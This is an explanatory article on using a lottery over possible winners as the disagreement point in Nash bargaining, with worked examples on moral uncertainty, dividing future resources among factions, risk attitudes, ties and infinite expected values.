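# Using a lottery over possible winners as the disagreement point when dividing future resources

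## Bargaining and the outcome if no one agrees

A lottery disagreement point is a lottery used as the fallback in a negotiation over how to divide resources. The parties imagine a draw in which one of them wins everything, each with a stated probability, and each compares any proposed deal with its chances in that draw. A more familiar fallback is the realized balance of power, meaning what each party can secure for itself once everyone knows who is strong and who is weak. Philosophers have considered the lottery for cases where one person is undecided between conflicting moral theories, and writers on the long-term future have considered it for rival human factions that may one day divide a very large stock of resources. The idea draws on bargaining theory, which grew out of a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash.

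Suppose that A and B face a fixed stock of future resources, and that without a deal one of them will win all of it. A has an 80% chance of winning and B has a 20% chance. If they wait to bargain until the contest is over (ex post), the winner already holds everything and owes the loser nothing. The loser has nothing the winner wants, and no division of the stock would make the winner better off. If they bargain before the contest (ex ante), each has only a chance of winning. If having the whole stock is worth 1 and having none is worth 0, A's expected value without a deal is 0.8 and B's is 0.2. B is in a weak position, but it can offer to give up its 20% chance of leaving A with nothing.

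### Utility and the bargaining problem

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are expected utilities. A utility is a number assigned to an outcome, and it is higher when the party likes the outcome more. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash took this idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games, which bases the numbers on choices among gambles. In his example, a Mr. Smith knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac, and he can compare that prospect with others. If his comparisons are consistent in a few ways, they can be represented by a utility function in which the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the expected utility. For A it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

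The zero and the unit of each party's utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so A's 0.8 and B's 0.2 can't be compared as amounts of satisfaction. A's 0.8 is the utility of its gamble, which may differ from the utility of 80% of the stock because A may dislike risk. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of its share. A would then be as content with 64% of the stock for certain as with its gamble, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, and B would be as content with 4% as with its own gamble. Both parties would prefer any division that gives A more than 64% and less than 96% to letting the contest run.

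A bargaining problem consists of the possible agreements, the outcome if the parties disagree, and their preferences over all of these (Osborne 2018, *ECO2030* lecture slides). Each agreement corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the two parties' utilities. These points form a set U, and the disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) gives the parties' utilities if they do not agree. The usual theory assumes that U is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity is easy to satisfy because the parties can always agree to toss a coin between two agreements, which gives a point on the straight line between them. The theory also assumes that some agreement is better for both parties than d. This assumption fails after A has won, so A and B no longer have a bargaining problem in Nash's sense.

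The Pareto frontier consists of the options from which no party can gain without another losing. For A and B, it is every division that uses the whole stock. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) gives another example. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both views, leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the first and 0 on the second, and an attempt to eradicate a disease scores 15 and 9. All three lie on the frontier, because switching from any one to another lowers the score on one of the views. A fourth proposal, to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals, scores −50 and 0. Cash transfers score higher on both views, so Abdullah can reject the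 migraine study without deciding which view is right.

### Nash's solution

The frontier usually holds many points, and the parties disagree about which one to pick. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)\in U}\,(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)\quad\text{with } u_1\ge d_1,\; u_2\ge d_2$$

Nash derived the product formula from conditions that Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states as four axioms. The agreement must lie on the frontier. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties must get the same utility. Changing the zero or unit of a party's utility scale must not change the agreement. Finally, if the parties would choose an agreement from a set, they must also choose it from any subset that contains it. Theorists dispute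 this last axiom, and most rival solutions replace it.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the straight line from it to (1, 1) would also lie in the set, and the product would exceed 1 somewhere on that line. So the whole set lies under the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on that line. If the whole square were available, (1, 1) would be the answer by the first two axioms. The real set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so (1, 1) is still the answer by the last axiom.

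Nash's numerical example is a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he has. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box, so Bill loses 8 units of utility and Jack gains 9. Jack gives Bill everything but the hat, so Jack loses 4 and Bill gains 20. Bill's net gain is 12 and Jack's is 5, and the product of the two is 60. If Bill also gave up the box, the net gains would be 8 and 6, and the product would be only 48. The difference between 12 and 5 does not show that the trade is unfair, because the two utility scales have no common unit.

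Attitudes to risk affect the result, which is relevant when the default is itself a gamble. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get zero if talks fail. The Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate is more averse to risk, with a payoff equal to the square root of t, the tariff drops to one third, which favours the Union. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) finds an effect in the same direction in a quite different model, in which each player picks a level of toughness and more toughness raises the risk of breakdown.

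Nash also considered lotteries in his paper, noting that the "fair bargain" might itself be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. When a lottery is the disagreement point, it is instead the outcome the parties avoid, or improve on, by making a deal.

### How the default moves the deal

Suppose for simplicity that each party's utility equals its share of the stock. Maximizing the product then gives A a share of (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2. In other words, each party first takes its disagreement payoff, and the two split the rest evenly.

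| Disagreement point (A, B) | Left to split | Agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.6 | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | (0.8, 0.2) |

The division here depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks. Raising A's fallback by 0.4 increases A's share by 0.2, but raising both fallbacks by 0.4 does not change the division. In the last row, the fallbacks add up to the whole stock, so each party gets a share equal to its chance of winning.

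The direction of the effect does not depend on straight-line utilities, or on Nash's solution in particular. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) examines the best-known solutions and reports that under each of them, if one party's disagreement payoff rises and the others' stay put, that party's payoff from the agreement rises too. It need not be the only one to gain, however. (With two parties and a deal on the frontier it must be, since there one side's gain is the other's loss.)

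A party with a good fallback loses little when talks fail, so it can hold out for more. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) formalized this in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* for bargainers who take turns making offers. In one of their two models, every refusal carries a small risk that negotiations break down for good. The expected loss from refusing an offer is that risk multiplied by the gap between the deal the party expects and its breakdown payoff, so the loss is smaller when the breakdown payoff is better. In equilibrium, each side offers the other just enough that it gains nothing by refusing. As the risk shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

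### Predicting the default and choosing it

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is a fact about the world, and whoever applies the theory has to predict it, which can be difficult. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways for talks to fail. A party may leave and take its best opportunity elsewhere, an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may continue forever without agreement. If the parties settle to avoid delay, the disagreement point should be what they would get during an endless impasse. In a strike, for example, that is each side's income while the strike lasts. If they settle because of the risk of a breakdown, the disagreement point should be what they would get after one.

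An opportunity elsewhere works differently. Suppose A and B are equally patient, an impasse is worth nothing to either, and A has an outside option worth 0.4. An economist who put the disagreement point at (0.4, 0) would predict a share of 0.7 for A, as in the table. In the model of Binmore and colleagues, with quick offers, A gets 0.5, the same as without the option, because nobody believes that A would leave a deal worth 0.5 for something worth 0.4. If the option is worth 0.6, A gets 0.6, less than the 0.8 the formula would give. In the 80/20 case, a contest that either side can start at will looks like an outside option, while one that might break out by accident looks more like a breakdown, so the two may support different deals.

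Sometimes the default is obvious. *Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the New Republic of *Star Wars*, which has a galaxy's resources, and a slug that possibly owns one leaf. They are at opposite ends of a regulated wormhole and can exchange only safe and simple goods, so the default is that each keeps what it started with. The post leaves open how to establish a default in general.

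A hypothetical or moral negotiation has no default outcome that anyone can look up, because no actual negotiation could fail. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, faces this problem with agents in far-apart regions of the universe who cooperate without any contact, each treating its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose. Because they never bargain, it is unclear what should count as the outcome without a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same problem with moral theories, and they say the task is to select some disagreement point that makes the resulting advice satisfactory. The objection that the default is not what would happen is serious when the default is a prediction, but it has little force against one chosen in this way, which is open instead to the objection that someone picked it for the sake of the answer.

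The lottery has drawn attention in two settings, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's is the first. One person has to act and is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of the parties, and the person's credence in each theory (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability) takes the place of its chance of winning. Someone who is 80% confident in one theory and 20% in another is a one-person version of the running example. No contest will ever settle which theory wins, so the default has to be chosen.

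The second setting is a struggle between groups of people with different values, where a contest could actually happen. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, deep ecologists and animal welfarists can fight for total control, with an expected value of 50 to each side, or make a deal worth 60 to each for certain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a larger case, in which the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources before AI abilities grow explosively, while neither knows which of them might dominate. If the parties bargain before the contest, the default at (0.8, 0.2) is a prediction of what happens without a deal. Once A has won, it can only be a standard that someone asks A to follow, and A may well question why it should.

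*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum version of the Forethought piece, argues for making deals early because bargains made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later ones reflect bargaining power. This somewhat overstates the difference, since early bargains reflect bargaining power too. A is four times as likely to win as B, so the default of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B gives A the stronger position. Not knowing who will win protects B from being left with nothing, but B's bargaining position is still no stronger than its odds of winning.

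## How the lottery is built and where it has no value

### From probabilities to a disagreement point

The 0.8 and 0.2 in the 80/20 case come from a calculation that works for any number of parties. List the parties and give each a probability of winning, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Find the option that each party would pick if it could decide alone. Then imagine a draw with those probabilities in which the winner's favourite option goes ahead, and work out what the draw is worth to each party. If p_j is party j's probability, a_j is its favourite option and u_i(a_j) is the utility that party i gets from that option, party i's disagreement payoff is

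$$d_i=\sum_j p_j\,u_i(a_j)$$

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the point with these coordinates the random dictator point.

In the 80/20 case, each side gets nothing if the other wins, so each side's payoff equals its chance of winning. A party's payoff is higher than its chance of winning if it partly likes what another party would do. Suppose that any of three factions could come to control many planets. A wants a single-faith society on all of them, B wants them left wild, and C wants as many happy people as possible. A's society would hold half as many happy people as C's, so A's victory is worth half as much to C as its own. A sees no value in a society without its faith. Each party's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best.

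| Winner | Probability | Utility to A | Utility to B | Utility to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the draw | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

C's payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45, more than double its chance of winning. C is less likely to win than B, but losing would hurt it less, so it can hold out for more in a negotiation. On scales from 0 to 1, a party's payoff from the draw is never below its probability of winning. The two are equal only if every rival's victory would be the worst possible outcome for the party.

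### Equal chances, credences and odds of winning

The probabilities can come from different places, and the formula is the same in each case.

One option is to give every party the same chance, for fairness. In the example, an equal draw is worth 1/3 to A, 1/3 to B and 1/2 to C. The result depends on how one counts the parties. If B's supporters split into two groups with the same aim, there would be four parties, and the chance of the planets staying wild would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

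When a person is unsure about ethics, the lottery's probabilities are their credences in different moral theories. Splitting a theory into two versions with the same favourite doesn't change that favourite's chance of winning, because the person's credence is divided between the versions. The lottery uses no resources because nobody actually runs it.

In a struggle between factions, the probabilities are forecasts of who would win. Only this kind of lottery can involve losses from fighting or end with no winner. If there might be no winner, the parties' chances of victory add up to less than 1, and the formula needs an extra term for what each party gets in that case. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, studies the general case, where the parties know the possible agreements but not what will happen if they don't agree, and characterizes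 a family of solutions that includes Nash's.

### Where the idea comes from

In voting theory, the draw is itself a way of making a decision, without bargaining. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes a scheme that draws one voter's ballot at random and adopts the alternative ranked first on it. Voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its owner does best to have ranked their true favourite first.

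Gibbard proved that very few schemes have this property. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, voters rank them without ties, and an alternative has no chance of adoption if everyone ranks some other alternative above it. Then any scheme that never rewards lying is a mixture of dictatorships, which picks one voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopts that voter's favourite. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. He thought such mixtures were "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions", and presented the result as bad news for anyone hoping to find a voting system that never rewards lying.

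The draw can miss a good compromise. Suppose A has an 80% chance of being the dictator and B has 20%, and a third plan is worth 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B. Both would prefer this plan to the draw, which is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, but the draw never selects it because it is nobody's favourite. Gibbard used a case of this form to prove that a scheme in which nobody gains by lying can avoid all such losses only if the same person always decides. Missing these compromises is a serious fault in a voting system, but a fallback needs to leave room for improvement, or the parties would have nothing to bargain over.

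The lottery is no longer immune to lying when it serves as the disagreement point. Nash's solution then picks the deal, so the result depends on how the parties value compromises as well as on their favourites, and a party can gain by misstating those values. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analyses a game in which two people dividing a set of goods choose what utility functions to report. For a class of solutions that includes Nash's, some equilibria of the game give the division a market would produce if both people had equal incomes and traded on their true preferences. Misreporting therefore need not lead to an absurd outcome.

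Bargaining theorists have also used the draw to test proposed solutions. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, calls this test midpoint domination. It considers the outcome each player would choose as dictator if the others had to get at least their disagreement payoffs. A solution passes if it gives every player at least their average payoff across these outcomes. De Clippel reports a theorem from Hervé Moulin's *Le choix social utilitariste* (1983) that Nash's solution is the only one that always picks a single agreement, passes this test and satisfies the last of Nash's axioms, about choosing from subsets. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, count the test among five "classical and uncontroversial" axioms, although the five together lead them to a different solution from Nash's. Rachmilevitch (2016), in *Weighted randomized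 dictatorship and the asymmetric Nash solution*, uses a draw with unequal chances to characterize the weighted Nash solution.

Nash's proof shows why his solution usually gives each player at least as much as an even draw to choose a dictator. After rescaling, the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash agreement is (1, 1), and the utilities at any available point add up to at most 2. A dictator who can't push the other player below 0 can therefore get at most 2. If each dictator's best outcome leaves the other player with exactly 0, an even draw is worth at most 1 to each player, which is no more than the Nash agreement gives.

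The condition about leaving the other player with 0 fails when one player partly likes the other's favourite. De Clippel gives an example with three basic options, worth (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) to the two players, where (0, 0) is the disagreement point. The first player's favourite is (2, 0) and the second's is (1, 1), which still gives the first player half as much as (2, 0). Nash's solution is (1, 1), but an even draw between the two favourites is worth 1.5 to the first player and 0.5 to the second, so the first player prefers the draw. If the draw becomes the disagreement point, the first player keeps the 1.5, because no available option is better for one player without being worse for the other. Replacing the old disagreement point with a lottery can therefore matter a lot to a party in C's position.

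Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalized Nash's solution to negotiations in which the parties have private information. One of his three axioms, the random-dictatorship axiom, says roughly that if giving each party an equal chance to dictate the terms leaves no way to make both better off, that draw should count as a solution. Myerson uses the draw to identify a fair result in simple cases, not as the outcome when talks fail, and his other axioms extend the answer to harder cases.

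The closest precedent for the lottery disagreement point is *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008), in which two players have no definite fallback. If they do not agree, one of them is picked at random, with equal probability, to choose the outcome. Neither player will accept less than the draw is worth to them, so they can discard every agreement that gives either of them less. Soileau argues that they then face a new bargaining problem over the remaining agreements, with a new draw between the two extremes. Each repetition at least halves the range of possible payoffs, so the process converges to a single point.

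Suppose, for example, that the second player can get at most 1 − x² when the first gets x. The first draw is worth 0.5 to each player. The second is worth about 0.604 to the first player and 0.625 to the second, and the third about 0.608 and 0.630. Later draws barely change these values. Applying Nash's solution once, with the first draw as the disagreement point, gives about 0.608 and 0.631. The two methods give nearly the same result here, but they are different rules. Soileau's rule, which repeats the draw, is much the same as the discrete Raiffa solution, an older rule that de Clippel cites from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*.

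### Ties between favourites

The formula assumes that each party has one favourite option. If a party has several, it gets the same payoff from winning whichever it picks, but the other parties may care a great deal about the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note in a footnote that the random dictator point is well defined only if, whenever one theory is indifferent between two or more top options, all the other theories are indifferent between them too. They leave open how to extend the definition.

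Ties are unlikely when every party wants the whole stock for itself. They are more likely among moral theories, since a theory may forbid a few things and rank the rest equally. Suppose that B values only planets that already have life, and that 60% of the planets are lifeless. If B wins, it will protect the planets with life. The lifeless ones could stay empty, go to A's society or go to C's, and B ranks these options equally. Even with A's 50% chance and C's 20% chance unchanged, the value of the draw depends on which option B picks.

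| Use of the lifeless planets if B wins | Draw's worth to A | Draw's worth to C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them empty | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Give them to A | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Give them to C | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Soileau's rule for ties is that the dictator must help the other player whenever they can do so without making themselves worse off. This always gives a definite answer with two players. With three, it rules out leaving the planets empty but doesn't determine the choice between A and C.

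Another rule is to pick at random among the tied options. With the three options in the table, the draw is then worth 0.56 to A and 0.54 to C. But these values depend on how finely one describes the options. If one counts two ways of leaving the planets empty as separate options, the random choice is among four options and both values fall, although nothing that matters to anyone has changed.

A better rule lets another party break the tie. Gibbard describes a fixed version, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the alternatives the dictator likes best. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) discusses the best-known random version, random serial dictatorship, which puts the parties in a random order and has each narrow the options to its favourites among those the earlier parties have left. Every party is indifferent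 among the options left at the end, so each party's payoff is definite. In the example, suppose that when B wins, the odds of A rather than C choosing next are 5 to 2, in proportion to their chances of winning. The draw is then worth about 0.63 to A and 0.57 to C.

Random serial dictatorship is known to sometimes produce a lottery that everyone would want to replace. Brandl and colleagues give a case with four people and four alternatives, a, b, c and d, in which it selects a and b with probability 5/12 each and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four people would prefer an even chance of a or b, whatever their exact utilities. Brandl and colleagues also prove that, with at least four people and four alternatives, no extension of random dictatorship can treat all people and all alternatives alike, rule out lotteries that everyone would want to replace, and give nobody a clear reason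 to lie. This is a real limitation for a voting system, but a disagreement point only has to be definite, and the parties can bargain their way out of an inefficient lottery. Random serial dictatorship therefore looks like a reasonable repair, although with unequal chances someone still has to decide who chooses next.

Near-ties remain a problem under all these rules, because a tiny change in what B wants can cause a large jump in C's fallback. If B even slightly preferred empty planets, it would have a unique favourite, so no tie-breaking rule would apply and the draw would be worth 0.45 to C. A slight preference for giving the planets to C would raise this to 0.63.

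### Theories that do not use expected utility

The calculation also assumes that every party judges a gamble by its expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this assumption about moral theories and concede that some theories do not fit it. Some of these violate transitivity by ranking x above y, y above z, and z above x. Such a theory may have no favourite option, in which case the calculation fails before any gambles are considered.

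Other theories clearly rank some outcomes above others but treat risk differently. Under the maximin rule, for example, a gamble is only as good as its worst possible outcome. If A in the 80/20 case follows this rule, the draw is worth 0 to A, because A might lose. With A's fallback at 0 and B's still at 0.2, the formula for an even split of the gains gives A a share of (1 + 0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, although A has an 80% chance of winning everything. Setting A's fallback at 0.8 instead would rule out a guaranteed half of the stock as a loss for A, even though a maximin party would gladly take that deal over the draw.

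Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not know how to adapt bargaining theory to such cases. They point out that the main rival approach, maximizing expected moral value across theories, has the same limitation. That is a fair defence of bargaining against that rival, but it does not help someone who has some credence in maximin and wants to know where to put the disagreement point.

### Futures with no expected value

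Even a party that uses expected utility may be unable to assign a value to the lottery. Nobody knows exactly how a faction's victory would turn out, so the utility of that victory is itself an average over many possible futures, and such an average does not always exist.

Suppose a future is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If a party's lottery includes this future, its disagreement point has infinite expected value. No deal of finite value could match that, and the gain from a deal of infinite value would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

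Bad futures make things worse. In the Pasadena game, which decision theorists have discussed since 2004, the outcome is worth 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\cdots$$

In this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If the same terms are rearranged so that each positive term is followed by two negative ones, they sum to about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value, even though every outcome is finite.

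Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the real future may have no expected value for anyone who values all lives equally wherever and whenever they occur, adds those values up, and ranks gambles by the expected total. In his model, life spreads to clusters so far apart that no disaster can strike all of them. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and it is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total amount of life is then certain to be finite, but very large totals are so likely that the expected amount is infinite. If life could be good or bad on the whole, good futures contribute positive infinity to the expected value and bad ones contribute negative infinity, so the expected value is undefined. This is true even if good futures are much more likely than bad ones, as long as the bad ones have some probability.

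If party j's victory has no expected value for party i, then party i's payoff from the lottery is undefined for any nonzero p_j, however small. Wilkinson considers the objection that growth can't go on forever, and replies that we do not know this, so the model should give unending growth some probability. This reply is weaker if a party may set aside possibilities it regards as too far-fetched. Wilkinson allows that response to a simpler argument, that somebody might one day play the Pasadena game, but he thinks it far less plausible to rule out the survival of life into the distant future.

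A deal between the factions also leads to an uncertain future, which under the same assumptions has no expected value either. In Wilkinson's example, expected value theory can't rank two breakfast cereals as equally good, even though choosing either gives exactly the same prospects for the future. Moving the disagreement point to the realized balance of power would therefore not help a party with these values.

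One remedy is to put a limit on utility. For example, a party could assign a future of value v the utility v/(1 + |v|), which always lies between −1 and 1. The Pasadena series then becomes 1/3 − 1/6 + 1/11 − 1/20 + …, which adds up to about 0.23 in any order. With such a limit, every gamble has an expected utility, and so does every draw. However, large differences in value then count for very little. An increase in value from 100 to 200 raises the utility only from about 0.990 to 0.995. A party that thinks twice as many good lives are twice as good, and takes risks accordingly, would therefore have to bargain on behalf of values it does not hold. The limit also makes the party more cautious about large gains, and under Nash's solution, such caution tends to weaken a party's position.

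Wilkinson treats limits of this kind as one form of sensitivity to risk, and the right form of risk sensitivity could make the troublesome gambles manageable. Wilkinson adds in the working-paper version, *The unexpected value of the future* (2022), that this may undermine a common argument for longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that do most for the far future. That would be awkward for people who are interested in dividing future resources because of that argument.

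The other remedy is to keep neutrality about risk and extend expected value theory with further rules for comparing gambles. Wilkinson argues that many existing proposals can't handle the prospects in his model, and describes a stronger theory that may. Some of the comparisons he wants from it are easy to accept. For example, if two options offer the same troublesome gamble but one also saves a child's life today, that one should rank higher. But a ranking isn't enough for Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies the sizes of the parties' gains. The extended theory would also have to measure how much better a deal is than the lottery. This is simple when the deal adds a fixed benefit to every possible future, but much harder when it changes who controls the future, as a division of resources would.

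A party avoids this problem if it is sure that the stock has a maximum size and that each unit can do only limited good or harm. Every outcome then lies within fixed limits, so the draw has an ordinary expected value. The 80/20 example meets this condition because A and B are dividing a fixed stock.

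## When the lottery gives proportional shares

In the 80/20 example, A had an 80% chance of winning everything and ended up with 80% of the stock. The two percentages match exactly under a few strong assumptions. Without them, the same odds can give A just over half of the stock in one case and 99% in another.

### The exact case

Suppose each party's utility is linear in resources, so that twice as much is twice as good. Suppose also that each party cares only about its own share, that every unit of the stock is equally useful, and that the draw uses up none of the stock, so the winner receives all of it.

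Let the whole stock be worth 1 to each party and nothing be worth 0. As before, the draw is then worth p_i to party i, the same as its chance of winning. A deal that gives party i the share x_i is worth x_i. No party accepts less than its fallback, so every x_i must be at least p_i. But the shares can't add up to more than 1, and the probabilities already add up to 1. If one party got more than its probability, another would get less. Only one division is left:

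$$x_i=p_i\quad\text{for every party } i$$

This argument works for any number of parties, and it doesn't use Nash's formula. Any rule that gives each party at least its fallback leads to the same division.

The drawback is that the parties gain nothing by agreeing to an 80/20 split instead of holding the lottery. The lottery point already lies on the Pareto frontier, and A values an 80% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed 80%. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes this in a footnote about parties that are neutral about risk and have mutually exclusive goals. An even coin toss between giving A 60% of the stock and giving A all of it would be equally good for both parties. The lottery default does rule out a guaranteed 70/30 split, because A would do better in the lottery.

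Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this indifference hard to accept in the moral case. They doubt that people who want to divide a charitable budget between two causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole budget. One explanation they consider is that utilities in such cases are not linear. If so, the exact case does not apply.

### Caution and appetite for risk

When the parties dislike risk, both can gain from a deal. In the earlier example with square-root utilities, any share for A between 64% and 96% was better for both than the draw. The 80/20 split is worth about 0.894 to A and 0.447 to B, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for the draw, so A gains only 0.094 while B gains 0.247. Moving a little of the stock from B to A would therefore increase A's gain by a larger percentage than it would reduce B's, which is why Nash's solution gives A slightly more than its odds, about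 82%.

The result changes much more if only one party is cautious. In the table, the cautious party has square-root utility and the other has linear utility.

| Who is cautious | Shares for A that both accept | A's share under Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% only | 80.0% |
| Both | 64% to 96% | 82.0% |
| Only A | 64% to 80% | 71.9% |
| Only B | 80% to 96% | 88.9% |

Caution hurts a party here because it makes the fallback less attractive. Babaioff and Feige (2019) note in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* that agents who dislike risk value any random fallback less, which makes a certain deal look better. Caution can help a party, though, if the possible deals are themselves gambles that could leave it worse off than no deal. The other side may then have to offer a very cautious party better terms to get its consent.

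An extreme example is the egoist described by the Center on Long-Term Risk, who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for further resources. Suppose B is this egoist, the copy needs 1% of the stock, and A's utility is linear. The lottery gives B a 20% chance of getting her copy. Under Nash's solution, A gets 99% of the stock and B gets 1%, so B is certain to get her copy. Her share is a twentieth of her probability of winning, yet her utility rises from 0.2 to 1, while A's rises only from 0.8 to 0.99. The essay compares this to buying insurance. B has little reason to demand a proportional share of 20%, because she has little use for anything beyond the 1%.

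Some parties might like risk. The same essay describes a hypothetical agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, an even chance of getting it is worth M²/2 to this agent, while half of the matter for certain is worth only M²/4. If A and B both valued resources this way, A would need 89.4% of the matter to match an 80% chance of getting it all, and B would need 44.7% to match its 20% chance. These add up to 134%, so no division can be as good as the draw for both, and the draw is the best they can do. The essay suggests that such agents are rare.

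They could still agree on how to hold the draw. For example, if a war would destroy a fifth of the stock, both could gain by drawing lots peacefully instead. A division can also be possible when only one of them is risk-loving. If A's utility is the square of its share and B's is the square root, both prefer a division to the draw when A's share is between 89.4% and 96%, and Nash's solution gives A about 93%.

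### When fighting destroys part of the stock

Now suppose that utilities are linear again, but that fighting would destroy 20% of the stock, whoever wins. A's fallback is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A deal avoids the loss, so both sides gain if A gets between 64% and 84% of the stock. The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of interval for states that could go to war.

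Nash's solution splits the saved 0.2 evenly, so A gets 74% and B gets 26%. More generally, if fighting destroys a fraction c of the stock and there are n parties, and each can accept an equal part of the saving, party i's share is

$$x_i=(1-c)\,p_i+\frac{c}{n}$$

The more destructive the fight, the further the shares move from the odds towards equality. If half the stock would be lost, A gets 65%, and if nearly all of it would be lost, A gets little more than half. Evenly matched parties get equal shares however much the fight would destroy. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two bull seals that could split a harem of 100 cows evenly and avoid injury.

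Other bargaining solutions also split the saving evenly. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a solution standard if it never picks an outcome when another would be better for everyone, treats symmetric parties alike, and doesn't depend on the choice of utility scales. When the frontier is a straight line, as it is here, every standard solution gives each party at least half of the most it could gain, so each gets half of the saving.

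To keep the shares at 80/20, the parties need a rule that divides the saving unequally. The weighted Nash solution raises each party's gain to the power of its weight w_i:

$$\max_{u\in U}\;\prod_i (u_i-d_i)^{w_i}\quad\text{with } u_i\ge d_i$$

If the weights add to 1 and the frontier is this straight line, each party's fraction of the saving equals its weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A gets 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8 and B gets 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, so their shares again match the odds.

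The shares match the odds only if the destruction lowers both fallbacks in proportion to the odds. Otherwise, the party that bears less than its proportional part of the loss gets a share larger than its chance of winning. If the whole loss of 0.2 fell on A, the fallbacks would be 0.6 and 0.2, and the weighted solution would give A 76%. If it fell on B, the fallbacks would be 0.8 and 0, and A would get 96%.

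Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a person's credences as the weights, but bargaining theory permits any positive weights. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, provide axioms and a bargaining procedure that cover each weighted version, so the theory does not single out the probabilities of winning as the right weights.

Another argument for using weights equal to the probabilities concerns how the parties are counted. Suppose B's supporters split into two groups, each with a 10% chance of winning. The unweighted solution now divides the saved 0.2 into three equal parts, so A's share drops from 74% to about 70.7% and the two groups together get 29.3% instead of 26%, even though only the number of negotiators has changed. With the weights, the split has no effect, because raising a number to the power 0.1 twice and multiplying the results is the same as raising it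 to the power 0.2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage of the weighted rule, since it is often unclear whether two similar moral theories are really one.

### Goals that overlap and resources that differ

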